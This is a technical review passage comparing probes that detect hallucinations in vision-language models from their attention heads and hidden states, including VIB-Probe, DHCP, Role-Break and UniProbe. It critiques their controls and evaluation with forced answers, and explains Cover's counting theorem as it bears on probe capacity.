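Stacking clearly improves the results for heads, but a single probe on one well-chosen hidden state does about as well as any of the ensembles, presumably because a hidden state already sums the contributions of many heads. The remaining differences are too small to interpret, because the test set has only about 390 answers, of which 60 to 80 are correct, and the scores vary by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs. On MMMU-Pro, the stacked hidden states beat the stacked heads for all three models, also by small margins.

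Reducing the number of inputs to the hidden-state probes made a much larger difference than choosing between heads and hidden states. Miyazato and colleagues did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces a long vector with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of its variation as possible. It shortened the hidden states from about 4,000 numbers to the width of a single head. Without PCA, the best single hidden state scored 0.755, 0.775 and 0.721 on the three models, roughly 0.1 lower each time. The probes had about 3,100 training answers, in most cases fewer than the number of inputs before PCA, and all of them already had a penalty on large weights.

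The ensemble also increases the running time. Collecting every head's output at every token made answering 23% slower, and collecting the hidden states as well more than doubled the time. Extracting activations accounted for most of the increase, and the probes themselves took a fraction of a millisecond.

### VIB-Probe: all heads at once

Zhang and colleagues train one detector, VIB-Probe, on the outputs of all heads in all layers. They record the outputs at the answer token for a yes/no question, and at the last token of each sentence or labelled segment for a caption. With LLaVA-1.5-7B this gives 131,072 numbers, most of which probably have little to do with whether the image supports the text. To avoid fitting irrelevant detail, VIB-Probe compresses its input into a short, noisy code and adds a penalty for the information that the code retains.

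The theory behind this is the information bottleneck. Let v be the head outputs, y the label and z the code. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Its unit here is the nat, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question carries 0.69 nats. A good code contains a lot of information about the label and little else about the input, so the aim is to minimise

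β I(v; z) − I(z; y)

where β sets the price of keeping information. Neither term can be computed exactly, because both depend on probability distributions that nobody knows. The "variational" part of the name refers to replacing each term with a bound that a computer can calculate.

The mutual information I(z; y) between the code z and the label y equals H(y) − H(y | z), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the code minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(y) depends only on the dataset, so training does not affect it. For any classifier q that predicts the label from the code, the average loss, −log q(y | z), is at least H(y | z). H(y) minus this loss is therefore a lower bound on I(z; y), and reducing the loss raises the bound.

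Now the compression term. The encoder turns each input into a distribution of codes, p(z | v). I(v; z) is the average distance from these distributions to p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs. "Distance" here means the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since p(z) is unknown, the method substitutes a fixed distribution r(z), the standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The substitution is safe because

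average KL(p(z | v) ‖ r(z)) = I(v; z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

and the last term can't be negative. The left-hand side is thus an upper limit on the information that the code keeps. Putting the two bounds together gives the loss that VIB-Probe minimises:

average of [ −log q(y | z) + β KL(p(z | v) ‖ r(z)) ]

The first part is the ordinary loss of logistic regression, and the second is the penalty for information.

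A three-layer network reduces the 131,072 inputs to 1,024, then 512, then 256 numbers, and two further blocks process the result. The encoder then outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the 256 dimensions of the code z. During training, it samples z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, which lets gradients pass back through μ and σ. At test time, z = μ. A linear layer converts z into a single score s, and the sigmoid function turns s into a probability of hallucination.

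For these normal distributions the penalty has a simple formula, summed over the 256 dimensions:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a KL penalty of zero, but it contains only noise. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2 nats. Keeping the mean at 0 and reducing σ to 0.1 raises it to 1.8 nats. The penalty therefore increases both when the encoder makes inputs differ from one another and when it encodes them precisely.

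In VIB-Probe, Zhang and colleagues gradually raise β, the weight on the penalty, to at most 0.0003. If the unweighted penalty were 2 nats for each of the 256 dimensions, the code could hold up to 512 nats, but the penalty would add only 0.15 to the loss after weighting. The bottleneck therefore discourages unnecessary detail but leaves room for several hundred times more information than the label, which contains at most 0.69 nats. It also comes late in the network, after a first layer with 134 million weights has mixed all the heads.

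### How well VIB-Probe detects hallucinations

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For POPE and AMBER, they supplied both "Yes" and "No" as forced answers. The table gives AUROC and AUPRC, averaged over the four models, for the detector, a probe on the last layer's hidden state, and DHCP, a detector built on attention weights.

| Benchmark | Hidden-state probe | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
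|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.939 / 0.941 | 0.951 / 0.943 | 0.959 / 0.956 |
| AMBER | 0.749 / 0.743 | 0.837 / 0.830 | 0.845 / 0.843 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.784 / 0.705 | 0.848 / 0.785 | 0.867 / 0.804 |
| COCO captions | 0.718 / 0.626 | 0.730 / 0.647 | 0.750 / 0.673 |

VIB-Probe has the highest average everywhere, but it leads DHCP by only 0.01 to 0.03. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the smaller leads may not be reliable.

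To test the bottleneck, the team removed the KL term and kept the rest of the network. On M-HalDetect, the AUPRC fell from 0.824 to 0.719 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.808 to 0.673 for Qwen2.5-VL. On POPE, it fell from 0.964 to 0.921 for Qwen2.5-VL. Without the KL term, the large network did about as well as the hidden-state probe on LLaVA-1.5 and worse on Qwen2.5-VL, where that probe had reached 0.711 on M-HalDetect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the information bottleneck is crucial. The test shows that this network needs some form of regularisation, but not that it has to be this one, because they tried no alternative, such as stopping training earlier or penalising large weights more heavily. Removing the KL term could also remove the noise, because nothing then stops the encoder from shrinking σ towards zero.

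Another test restricted the input to some of LLaVA-1.5's layers. These are the AUPRCs:

| Layers | POPE | M-HalDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.687 | 0.497 |
| 1–16 | 0.738 | 0.524 |
| 9–24 | 0.915 | 0.692 |
| 17–32 | 0.932 | 0.659 |
| 25–32 | 0.897 | 0.594 |
| All 32 | 0.970 | 0.824 |

Early layers contribute little on their own, perhaps because the model has not yet combined the image with the text. It is harder to explain why the best half of the layers scores 0.13 below the full set on M-HalDetect. In *EnsemHalDet*, a single layer's hidden state did nearly as well as everything combined. The benchmarks and measures differ, but if information about hallucination is easy to find in one middle layer, discarding the outer layers shouldn't lower the score this much.

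Zhang and colleagues also trained the detector on POPE's popular questions and tested it on the other benchmarks. The hidden-state probe lost 32.4% of its performance on M-HalDetect, while VIB-Probe lost less, and the researchers infer that the bottleneck removes patterns specific to one dataset. The tests on POPE's other settings are weak evidence for this because all three settings use the same 500 photographs. The researchers count them as 1,500 images and don't mention removing the training photographs before testing on the other settings.

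When the test images were rotated, blurred or brightened, VIB-Probe's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.965 to 0.888 on POPE, but only from 0.752 to 0.738 on COCO captions. The hidden-state probe fell much further on POPE, from 0.947 to 0.769. This is better evidence that VIB-Probe doesn't depend on fine visual detail, but it also doesn't show whether the bottleneck or the wider input is responsible for that robustness.

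### Suppressing the heads that raise the score

The same detector can steer the VLM while it writes. At each token, VIB-Probe computes the score s. If s is above a threshold (roughly the average score in training), the method picks out the heads that contribute most to it. Imagine multiplying a head's output o by a factor α that starts at 1. By the chain rule, the score changes with α at the rate g · o, where g is the gradient of s with respect to o. A positive value means that shrinking the head's output would lower the score. The method selects the 5% of heads with the largest values of |g · o|, about 51 in LLaVA-1.5, and sets

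α = 1 − λ max(0, g · o), with λ = 0.001

Then it reruns the step with the scaled outputs and samples a new token. It leaves a selected head's output unchanged if g · o is negative.

Hallucinations fell noticeably in captions for 500 COCO images. PAI, the strongest alternative on most of these measures, makes the model attend more to the image and subtracts the model's text-only predictions.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 CHAIR_i | LLaVA-1.5 CHAIR_s | LLaVA-1.6 CHAIR_i | LLaVA-1.6 CHAIR_s |
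|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 18.2% | 59.3% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| PAI | 14.4% | 46.7% | 9.2% | 35.3% |
| Head suppression | 14.1% | 44.9% | 8.7% | 32.1% |

CHAIR_s is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. For LLaVA-1.5, the advantage over PAI is nine captions out of 500. On POPE, suppression raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 84.1% to 88.2% for LLaVA-1.6.

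Zhang and colleagues describe the selected heads as having a "strong causal influence" on hallucination. The gradient passes through the detector and not through the VLM, so it shows which heads most affect the probe's score, but not whether they affect the model's next word. The CHAIR results are the only evidence that they do. The paper doesn't report a control that suppresses 51 random heads, ideally in the same layers and by the same amounts, or one that samples a new token without changing any head.

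These controls matter more because the intervention looks so small. With λ = 0.001, a head with g · o = 10 loses 1% of its output, and the paper doesn't give the usual size of these products. Unless they reach the hundreds, the changes are surprisingly small for a method that prevents hallucinations in one caption out of seven. Oddly, the method also scores every token, although the caption detector was trained only on the last tokens of sentences and segments.

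*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) compares its selected heads with random ones, a kind of control that VIB-Probe lacks. The researchers first looked for heads whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words. They then switched off these candidates one by one to see whether the hallucinated words became less probable, and ended up with 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Training a small add-on for these heads and adjusting them during generation reduced CHAIR_s from 37% to 23% on 400 images. The same kind of add-on trained for random heads in the same layers did no better than the baseline on a separate set of 200 images. So the choice of heads can matter, at least when researchers select them by their effect on the output. However, the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually present, 70% instead of 78%. VIB-Probe's results include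 no such figure, although a model can lower its CHAIR scores simply by mentioning fewer objects.

### The same head outputs with a linear probe

In *Role-Break*, Wang and colleagues reran VIB-Probe as a baseline for their own detector. Elsewhere in the paper, they trained a plain logistic regression on the same head outputs, with an L2 penalty (one on the sum of the squared weights). They wanted to know whether raw head outputs could replace the attention shares that their detector uses. But the experiment also serves as a test of VIB-Probe, since both detectors have the same input, and both results are averages over three random splits that never put the same image in training and test data. These are the AUROCs:

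| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B, linear | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VIB-Probe | Mean of six VLMs, linear | Mean of six VLMs, VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| AMBER | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.963 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.835 | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| COCO captions | 0.922 | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.931 |

The linear probe has 131,073 parameters and VIB-Probe has 135 million, but the linear probe scores higher in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average lead over all 24 is 0.005. VIB-Probe's clearest win is on POPE with MiniGPT-4, where it scores 0.929 against 0.907. Differences of this size are often no larger than the variation between splits, so the two probes are best treated as tied.

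Wang and colleagues may have run VIB-Probe badly, since their scores for it differ a good deal from the original ones. However, they say that they followed the original paper and its released code, and they had no reason to favour the linear probe, which was also a competitor to their own detector. For LLaVA-1.5 on M-HalDetect, they measured 0.826 where Zhang and colleagues had 0.900. One possible reason is that M-HalDetect has four descriptions of each image, and a large network could score higher on test images it had already seen. Zhang and colleagues mention separating images between training and test data for POPE and AMBER, but not for M-HalDetect. On COCO captions the rerun scored higher than the original, 0.910 against 0.752, but the rerun labels single nouns while the original labels whole sentences.

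If the tie holds, VIB-Probe's advantage over the hidden-state probe needs another explanation, and the input accounts for part of it. In the rerun, a linear probe on the last hidden state averaged 0.749 on M-HalDetect, compared with 0.834 for the linear probe on all head outputs. Both are L2-penalised logistic regressions, so a bottleneck can't explain the difference. The difference doesn't prove that heads are better to probe than hidden states, because the last layer is probably a poor choice of hidden state. In *EnsemHalDet*, the best single hidden state outperformed the best single head for all three models on CRAG-MM, and the competition team's seven hidden states all came from layers 13 to 19 of 40.

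The rest of the advantage seems to come from regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a model from fitting chance patterns. Removing the KL penalty lowered VIB-Probe's AUPRC by about 0.10 on M-HalDetect with LLaVA-1.5. Leaving out PCA lowered the AUROC of the hidden-state probes in *EnsemHalDet* by about 0.10. A linear probe with an L2 penalty matched the complete VIB-Probe. PCA, L2 penalties and noisy codes have little in common mathematically, except that each limits how closely a probe can fit its training data. The information bottleneck is therefore unlikely to isolate a hallucination signal in a way that simpler methods can't.

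The comparison isn't quite conclusive, because the linear probe and VIB-Probe differ in architecture as well as penalty. A direct test would keep VIB-Probe's encoder, replace the KL term with a carefully tuned weight penalty or early stopping, and use the same image-disjoint splits. Until someone runs that test, the linear probe is the better default for detection. It is also easier to inspect, because its score is the sum of one contribution from each head, whereas VIB-Probe's first layer mixes all the heads.

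## Probes on where attention heads look

VIB-Probe and the linear probe that matched it both use head outputs. A detector can instead use attention weights, which show where a head attends but not what it copies. According to several accounts, hallucination comes from misplaced attention to the image, so attention weights alone might be enough to detect it.

### DHCP: the whole attention map

In *DHCP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave a network every attention weight between the answer and the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the input is 589,824 numbers (576 visual tokens × 32 layers × 32 heads). The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and about 75.5 million parameters. For captions, the method averages the attention weights over all generated tokens, so one or two hallucinated words in a long caption have little effect on the input.

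The team wrote 326,448 POPE-style questions about 18,136 COCO images, had the VLM answer them, and labelled each answer right or wrong. On questions about new COCO images, 13% of LLaVA's answers were wrong. The detector flagged 86% of these wrong answers, and 82% of all the answers it flagged were wrong.

On a yes/no question, a system can flip any answer that the detector flags as wrong. The final answer is right exactly when the detector is right, so the accuracy after flipping equals the detector's accuracy. On POPE, flipping raised LLaVA's accuracy from 88.5% to 95.6% on random questions, from 87.3% to 97.5% on popular ones and from 85.2% to 95.2% on adversarial ones.

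These are large gains, but some of them may come from the detector learning which objects the questions tend to ask about. LLaVA alone correctly answers "no" for 97.8% of the absent objects in the random setting and 95.5% in the popular setting. After the detector flips answers, accuracy on absent objects falls to 95.1% in the random setting but rises to 98.9% in the popular setting, where the objects are common ones that often appear in "no" questions in the training data.

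The gains also disappeared on photographs from another collection, GQA. The detector's accuracy for LLaVA was 84.9%, while a detector that never flagged anything would have reached 89.4%. Flipping flagged answers would have lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 4.5 points, and it would have lowered the other three VLMs' accuracy too. The training procedure may partly explain this, because it oversampled wrong answers and so made the detector more likely to flag an answer. The GQA labels, which came from an automatic segmentation model, may also contain errors.

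On AMBER, the detector for InstructBLIP had an F1 score of 95 on objects but only 50 on attributes and 56 on relations. The object questions are an easy test because their correct answer is always "no".

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also examined the false alarms, which are correct answers that the detector flagged. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The gap averaged 0.49 for the false alarms and 0.79 for correct answers that the detector did not flag. They argue that many of the false alarms were lucky guesses and deserved a warning. The result also suggests that DHCP partly measures the model's confidence, which is available from the output without a probe.

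Other researchers have reused DHCP. *MHSA* (2026) adopts it as its detector. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it as a baseline, but first averages the attention over all heads in a layer. This probably makes the baseline weaker than the original, because averaging over heads was the only simplification that clearly hurt performance in the *Role-Break* experiments.

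### Role-Break: four attention shares per head

Wang and colleagues use far fewer numbers. At the token they want to check, they sort everything a head can attend to into four groups: the system prompt (the fixed opening text), the image, the user's text and the text generated so far. For each head, they add up the attention weights in each group, which gives four shares that sum to 1. On a yes/no question, the generated text is only the answer word.

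The researchers call a head's average attention shares on grounded tokens its "faithful role", and a departure from that role on hallucinated tokens a "Role-Break". They prefer this to a simple rule such as "the model attends too little to the image" because no such rule fit their results. On hallucinated tokens, some heads attended more to the image and others less, and the typical direction reversed between POPE and COCO captions. When they grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated caption words by attention pattern, one group had unusually low attention to the image, another had unusually high attention to it, and a third had unusually high attention to the generated text.

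The four shares contain some redundancy, since any three of them fix the fourth. The detector therefore converts them into three log-ratios:

u₁ = √(3/4) · ln[(system · image · user)^(1/3) / generated]

u₂ = √(2/3) · ln[image / (system · user)^(1/2)]

u₃ = √(1/2) · ln(system / user)

The first compares the whole prompt with the generated text, the second compares the image with the rest of the prompt, and the third compares the system prompt with the user's text. The constants put the three on a common scale. Each coordinate is then centred and scaled for each head:

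r = (u − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation on grounded training tokens.

Suppose a head usually gives 0.4 of its attention to the system prompt, 0.4 to the image, 0.1 to the user's text and 0.1 to the generated text. Then u₂ is √(2/3) · ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.57. At the word "bench", the image's share falls to 0.2 and the system prompt's share rises to 0.6, so u₂ drops to −0.17. If σ is 0.25, r is about −3, a large departure from this head's usual behavior.

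LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 3,072 coordinates, three for each head. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty and 3,073 parameters turns them into a probability of hallucination. Its AUROC averaged 0.932 over six VLMs and four benchmarks. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 0.970 on POPE, 0.981 on AMBER, 0.852 on M-HalDetect and 0.929 on COCO captions. It beat the other detectors in 21 of the 24 model-benchmark combinations, but its average lead over a linear probe on raw head outputs was only 0.009. Its main advantage over that probe is that it needs about 43 times fewer inputs.

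The comparison with DHCP is less fair because Wang and colleagues trained it on about 4,800 examples for each POPE setting. That is very few for a network with 75 million parameters, and a small fraction of what its designers used.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues built the detector up one step at a time. The table gives the average AUROC over the six VLMs:

| Input to the linear probe | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
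|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shares, averaged over the heads in each layer | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.769 | 0.839 |
| Raw shares, each head separate | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.843 | 0.942 |
| Full method, each head separate | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| Full method, averaged over heads | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.833 |

Keeping the heads separate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On POPE, though, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 account for most of the loss from averaging them. The other four VLMs lose only two or three points.

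Centring, scaling and log-ratios add almost nothing. For the first two, this follows from the algebra of a linear probe:

w · (u − μ)/σ = (w/σ) · u − w · μ/σ

The right-hand side is another linear probe on the original u, with different weights and a different constant. The L2 penalty can break this equivalence, but the pipeline avoids the problem by standardising all its inputs. The detector therefore doesn't need the idea of a role. A classifier given the raw shares, with no record of what is normal for each head, does equally well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these steps mainly help with interpretation.

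They also shuffled the heads at random for each token, which preserves the sizes of the deviations but not which head they belong to. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.882 on POPE and from 0.913 to 0.796 on captions. Shuffling the four groups within each head did similar damage. (These tests used deviations of the raw shares and a smaller set of captions, so the starting points differ slightly from the main results.)

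The paper overstates the importance of dividing attention into four groups when it calls the division "uniquely enabling". A probe that used only the share of each head's attention on the image averaged 0.916 over all benchmarks, compared with 0.932 for the full method. On POPE, a probe that used only the share on the user's text did almost as well (0.961) as one that used all four shares (0.965).

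Small neural networks did not clearly outperform the linear probe. A two-layer network had an AUROC of 0.964 on POPE, 0.983 on AMBER, 0.817 on M-HalDetect and 0.937 on captions. It outperformed the linear probe only on AMBER, which has by far the most questions, so a more flexible probe might help if researchers had more labels.

### What forced answers measure

For POPE and AMBER, Wang and colleagues insert both "Yes" and "No" as answers to every question and label the wrong one as hallucinated. They train and test the probe on these answers, not on the VLM's own.

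LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 86.4% of POPE questions correctly, so in 86.4% of the hallucinated cases the inserted answer is one the model would not have given, and only 13.6% are mistakes it would have made. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting a conflict between the inserted answer and the model's own.

How well can be worked out exactly. Take a score of 1 if the inserted answer differs from the model's own and 0 if it matches, and let a be the probability that the model's own answer is right. A hallucinated case scores 1 with probability a, because a wrong insertion conflicts with a right answer. A grounded case scores 0 with probability a, because a right insertion matches a right answer. Now draw one case of each kind at random:

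- The hallucinated case scores higher with probability a × a = a².
- The two tie with probability a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a = 2a(1 − a), and AUROC counts a tie as half.

AUROC = a² + a(1 − a) = a

This score would have an AUROC of 0.864 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. But it gives no information about when the model is wrong, because it rates all of the model's own answers as grounded.

The probability that the model assigned to the inserted word raises the figure further, to 0.933. The probe reached 0.970. Most of the probe's gain over 0.5 can therefore be obtained from the model's answer and its confidence in that answer, and the probe appears to add only the remaining 0.037.

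Even that addition needn't reflect an ability to recognise mistakes. Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" sum to 1, and the model is always less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Its wrong answers might have probabilities around 0.6, for example, and its right ones around 0.95. Ranking the inserted answers by probability then puts a hallucinated case and a grounded case in the wrong order only if the model erred on both questions. The AUROC is

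1 − (1 − a)²

or 0.98 for LLaVA. A score could therefore exceed the probe's 0.970 and still favour the model's own answer on every single question. Wang and colleagues don't make either calculation, so this is an inference from their published numbers. It shows that the AUROC is compatible with a probe that mostly detects the model's own answer, not that the probe works this way.

Flipping is a better test because it applies the probe to the model's actual answers. The table compares all six VLMs on POPE. The accuracy column also gives the AUROC of the simple match-or-conflict score.

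| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability of the inserted answer | AUROC, probe | Accuracy after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.864 | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.893 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.875 | 0.939 | 0.972 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.979 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.921 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.959 | 0.844 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.657 | 0.728 | 0.931 | 0.845 |

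For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.970 and produced a gain of 2.9 points. Its AUROC on adversarial questions was 0.943, but the paper reports almost no net gain on those questions for the two LLaVA and two Qwen models. By the rule that applied to DHCP, this means the probe's verdicts on those answers were about as accurate as never flagging anything. InstructBLIP gained 0.3 points across POPE, despite an AUROC of 0.959.

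For MiniGPT-4, however, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.931. If it depended only on answer probabilities, its AUROC could be at most 1 − 0.343², or 0.88, so it clearly uses information that the model's answers don't reflect. Flipping answers also raised the model's accuracy by almost 19 points, but the model is strongly biased towards "yes", and correcting that bias might have achieved part of the same gain.

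The evidence for the probe is also stronger on AMBER. Flipping answers there raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.5% to 91.3%, removing nearly half of its errors. The probe's AUROC of 0.981 is slightly above 0.973, the maximum that answer probabilities could reach. However, a probe that recognised AMBER's existence questions, about a third of the total, could correct every mistaken "yes" on them without using the image.

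Role-Break's flipping results may understate what its probe can do. Half of the probe's training cases were hallucinated, but only about one in seven of LLaVA's own POPE answers is wrong, and Role-Break did not adjust the threshold for the difference. DHCP, trained on the model's own answers and with far more examples, raised LLaVA's POPE accuracy by about nine points. So attention weights may well contain more information about real mistakes than Role-Break's flipping shows, at least on COCO images.

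### Why the paper's controls don't settle it

Wang and colleagues ran two controls for problems that forced answers could cause. In the first, they trained a classifier that received only the inserted word, "Yes" or "No". Its AUROC was 0.500, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the word alone. But a conflict depends on both the inserted word and the answer the model would have given, and the classifier did not receive that answer.

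The second control trains and tests the probe on the "Yes" insertions alone, then on the "No" insertions alone. The inserted word is now constant, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's AUROC is still 0.966 for "Yes" and 0.969 for "No". The match-or-conflict score would survive this control as well. Let t be the share of present objects for which the model's own answer is "yes", and n the share of absent objects for which it is "no". With only "Yes" inserted, the hallucinated cases are the absent objects, and the same counting as before gives

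AUROC = tn + ½[t(1 − n) + (1 − t)n] = (t + n)/2

POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, so (t + n)/2 is the model's accuracy, a. A probe that detected only the model's answer would get the same AUROC in each half as in the full set.

Two other results in the paper fit this reading. First, the overall size of the deviations across all heads, used as a single score, had an AUROC of 0.866 on POPE but only 0.555 on captions for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This pattern would make sense if an unexpected word disturbs many heads at once, because the POPE words are mostly insertions, while the model wrote the captions itself. Second, the probe needs few labels. With 50 examples of each class, it already reached an AUROC of 0.936 on POPE, about the same as using the probability of the inserted word.

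Attention at an inserted word may also depend on the answer the model had been about to give. The model computes its next-word probabilities at the last token of the prompt, and heads at the inserted word can attend to that token. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect in text experiments with Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers put a random word into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model typically answered that the word was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 gave this answer less often when the researchers added a representation of the word to the activations before the reply, but not when they added it after the reply.

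The paper suggests that certain attention heads could compare the word in the reply with the intended one, with the query representing the first and the key the second. This mechanism is speculative even in Claude, and nobody has shown it in LLaVA. But such a mechanism would produce different attention weights for expected and unexpected answers, which a linear probe could use.

The COCO caption results avoid the forced-answer problem because each VLM wrote its own captions, but they have a different weakness because the model has more generated text to attend to as a caption gets longer. Chen and colleagues found that two detectors based on summed attention depend heavily on a word's position.

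### UniProbe: attention as a graph

Summing attention over the image also discards a lot of detail. Suppose a caption mentions a bench, but the image shows a street without one. At the word "bench", a head might give 40% of its attention to patches of bare pavement. Its image share would also be 40% if it had given that attention to a real bench. DHCP's input shows which patches received the attention, but not what they contain.

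A graph can represent both. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, developed this approach for text-only models. Every token is a node, and attention weights connect it to earlier tokens. A graph neural network then updates the vector h for each token i by collecting "messages" from the tokens j it attends to:

new hᵢ = update(hᵢ, Σⱼ message(hᵢ, hⱼ, attentionᵢⱼ, typeᵢⱼ))

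The type indicates whether token j belongs to the prompt or the response, and the functions "update" and "message" are learned in training. Frasca and colleagues proved that one such layer can approximate Lookback Lens, an earlier detector that compares average attention to the prompt with average attention to the response. Role-Break's shares are sums of the same kind, so a network like this could in principle learn them too if they were the best features.

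Several of the same researchers extended the idea to images in August 2026. Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, in *UniProbe*, a project led from NVIDIA, build a graph from the response tokens and from the image patches and question tokens that receive the most attention. Each node carries its hidden state from one layer, and each patch also carries its position in the picture. The detector alternates between three kinds of network:

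- a graph neural network, which passes information along the strongest attention connections;
- a vision transformer, which compares patches across the image;
- a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which processes the response in order.

A final linear layer assigns each response token a probability of being hallucinated. In the bench example, the detector could compare the state of the word "bench" with the states of the pavement patches it attended to.

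Samuel and colleagues report an F1 score of 63.1 on POPE, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier method they tested. A second version processes the response only from left to right, so it can run while the VLM generates text. If it flags a token, the system bans that token and picks another. This reduced object hallucinations by up to 55% and made generation only 6% slower. SPICE, a measure of caption quality, rose slightly from 0.214 to 0.222, so the captions probably didn't get worse.

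UniProbe's POPE score is hard to compare with earlier work. DHCP had an F1 score of 84 for LLaVA on its own, much larger set of POPE-style questions, so the amount and type of training data may matter as much as the architecture. Two of UniProbe's other benchmarks, HalLoc and MHALO, also consist wholly or partly of text into which people or programs inserted errors. As with forced answers, a detector can do well on them by noticing words that the model would not have written. Samuel and colleagues address this by fine-tuning UniProbe on captions from the VLM it will monitor, with labels from CHAIR.

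How much the structure itself contributes is less clear. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several probes on hidden states from the middle of the decoder, using unedited responses with a label for every word. Averaged over five VLMs, a linear probe had an F1 score of 56.0, a small neural network 57.4, and a GRU that reads the response in both directions 57.8. Adding word order, one of UniProbe's three ingredients, improved the score by less than two points. The comparison includes no graph-based detector, so the value of attention connections and image positions on this kind of data remains untested. GPT-6.1-sol, which received the image and the finished response but none of the VLM's activations, scored 70.5.

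## How many dimensions and many heads inflate probe accuracy

A linear probe on all the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B has far more inputs than labelled answers to learn from, so it can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Training a separate probe for each head keeps the number of inputs small, but with about a thousand heads, some will score well by luck.

### Why a perfect fit means nothing

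A linear probe puts a flat boundary between two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings of N points such a boundary can separate without error. The result became known as Cover's counting theorem after he published it more widely in 1965. It assumes that the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, and in D dimensions that no D + 1 lie on the same flat surface. There are 2ᴺ ways to sort the points into two classes, and the boundary can separate

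C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D)]

of them. For three points in the plane this gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is all of them. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. If the four are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are the ones that put opposite corners in the same class. For six points it gives 32 out of 64.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the old points that some line can separate. If a separating line can pass through the new point, a tiny shift of the line puts that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that count twice is C(N, D−1), and

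C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1)

A linear probe can therefore separate every labelling if N is at most D + 1, and exactly half of them if N is 2(D + 1). *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) defines a linear classifier's capacity by the point at which it can separate half the labellings.

One LLaVA head outputs 128 numbers, so its probe can fit any labels on 129 examples and half of all possible labellings on 258. It can fit over 99% of labellings with 220 examples but under 1% with 300. A probe on all the heads has 131,072 inputs and can fit any labels on up to 131,073 examples. POPE has 9,000 questions, or 18,000 cases if researchers pair each question with both "Yes" and "No", so the all-heads probe could separate them perfectly even if the labels were random.

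Even the much smaller Role-Break detector could in principle separate nearly every labelling of its training examples. It has 3,072 inputs, so half of all labellings are separable at 6,146 examples, and it trains on only about 4,800 for each POPE setting.

Real activations may not be in general position, in which case the probe has less freedom than the formula implies. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's result to data made of low-dimensional pieces and shows that the capacity depends on the number of dimensions the pieces span, not on how many numbers describe each point. For example, LLaVA's 4,096 raw attention shares in Role-Break vary in only 3,072 dimensions, because each head's four shares sum to 1.

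Perfect training accuracy on so few examples is therefore no evidence of a signal, and it doesn't determine how the probe should classify new examples. Cover called a new example ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. With no more training examples than dimensions, every new example is ambiguous. For random labels and large D, almost all new examples remain ambiguous until N reaches 2D, after which the ambiguous share falls roughly as 1/(N/D − 1). With ten training examples per dimension, it is still 11%. For a probe on all of LLaVA's heads, that ratio would require 1.3 million labelled answers.

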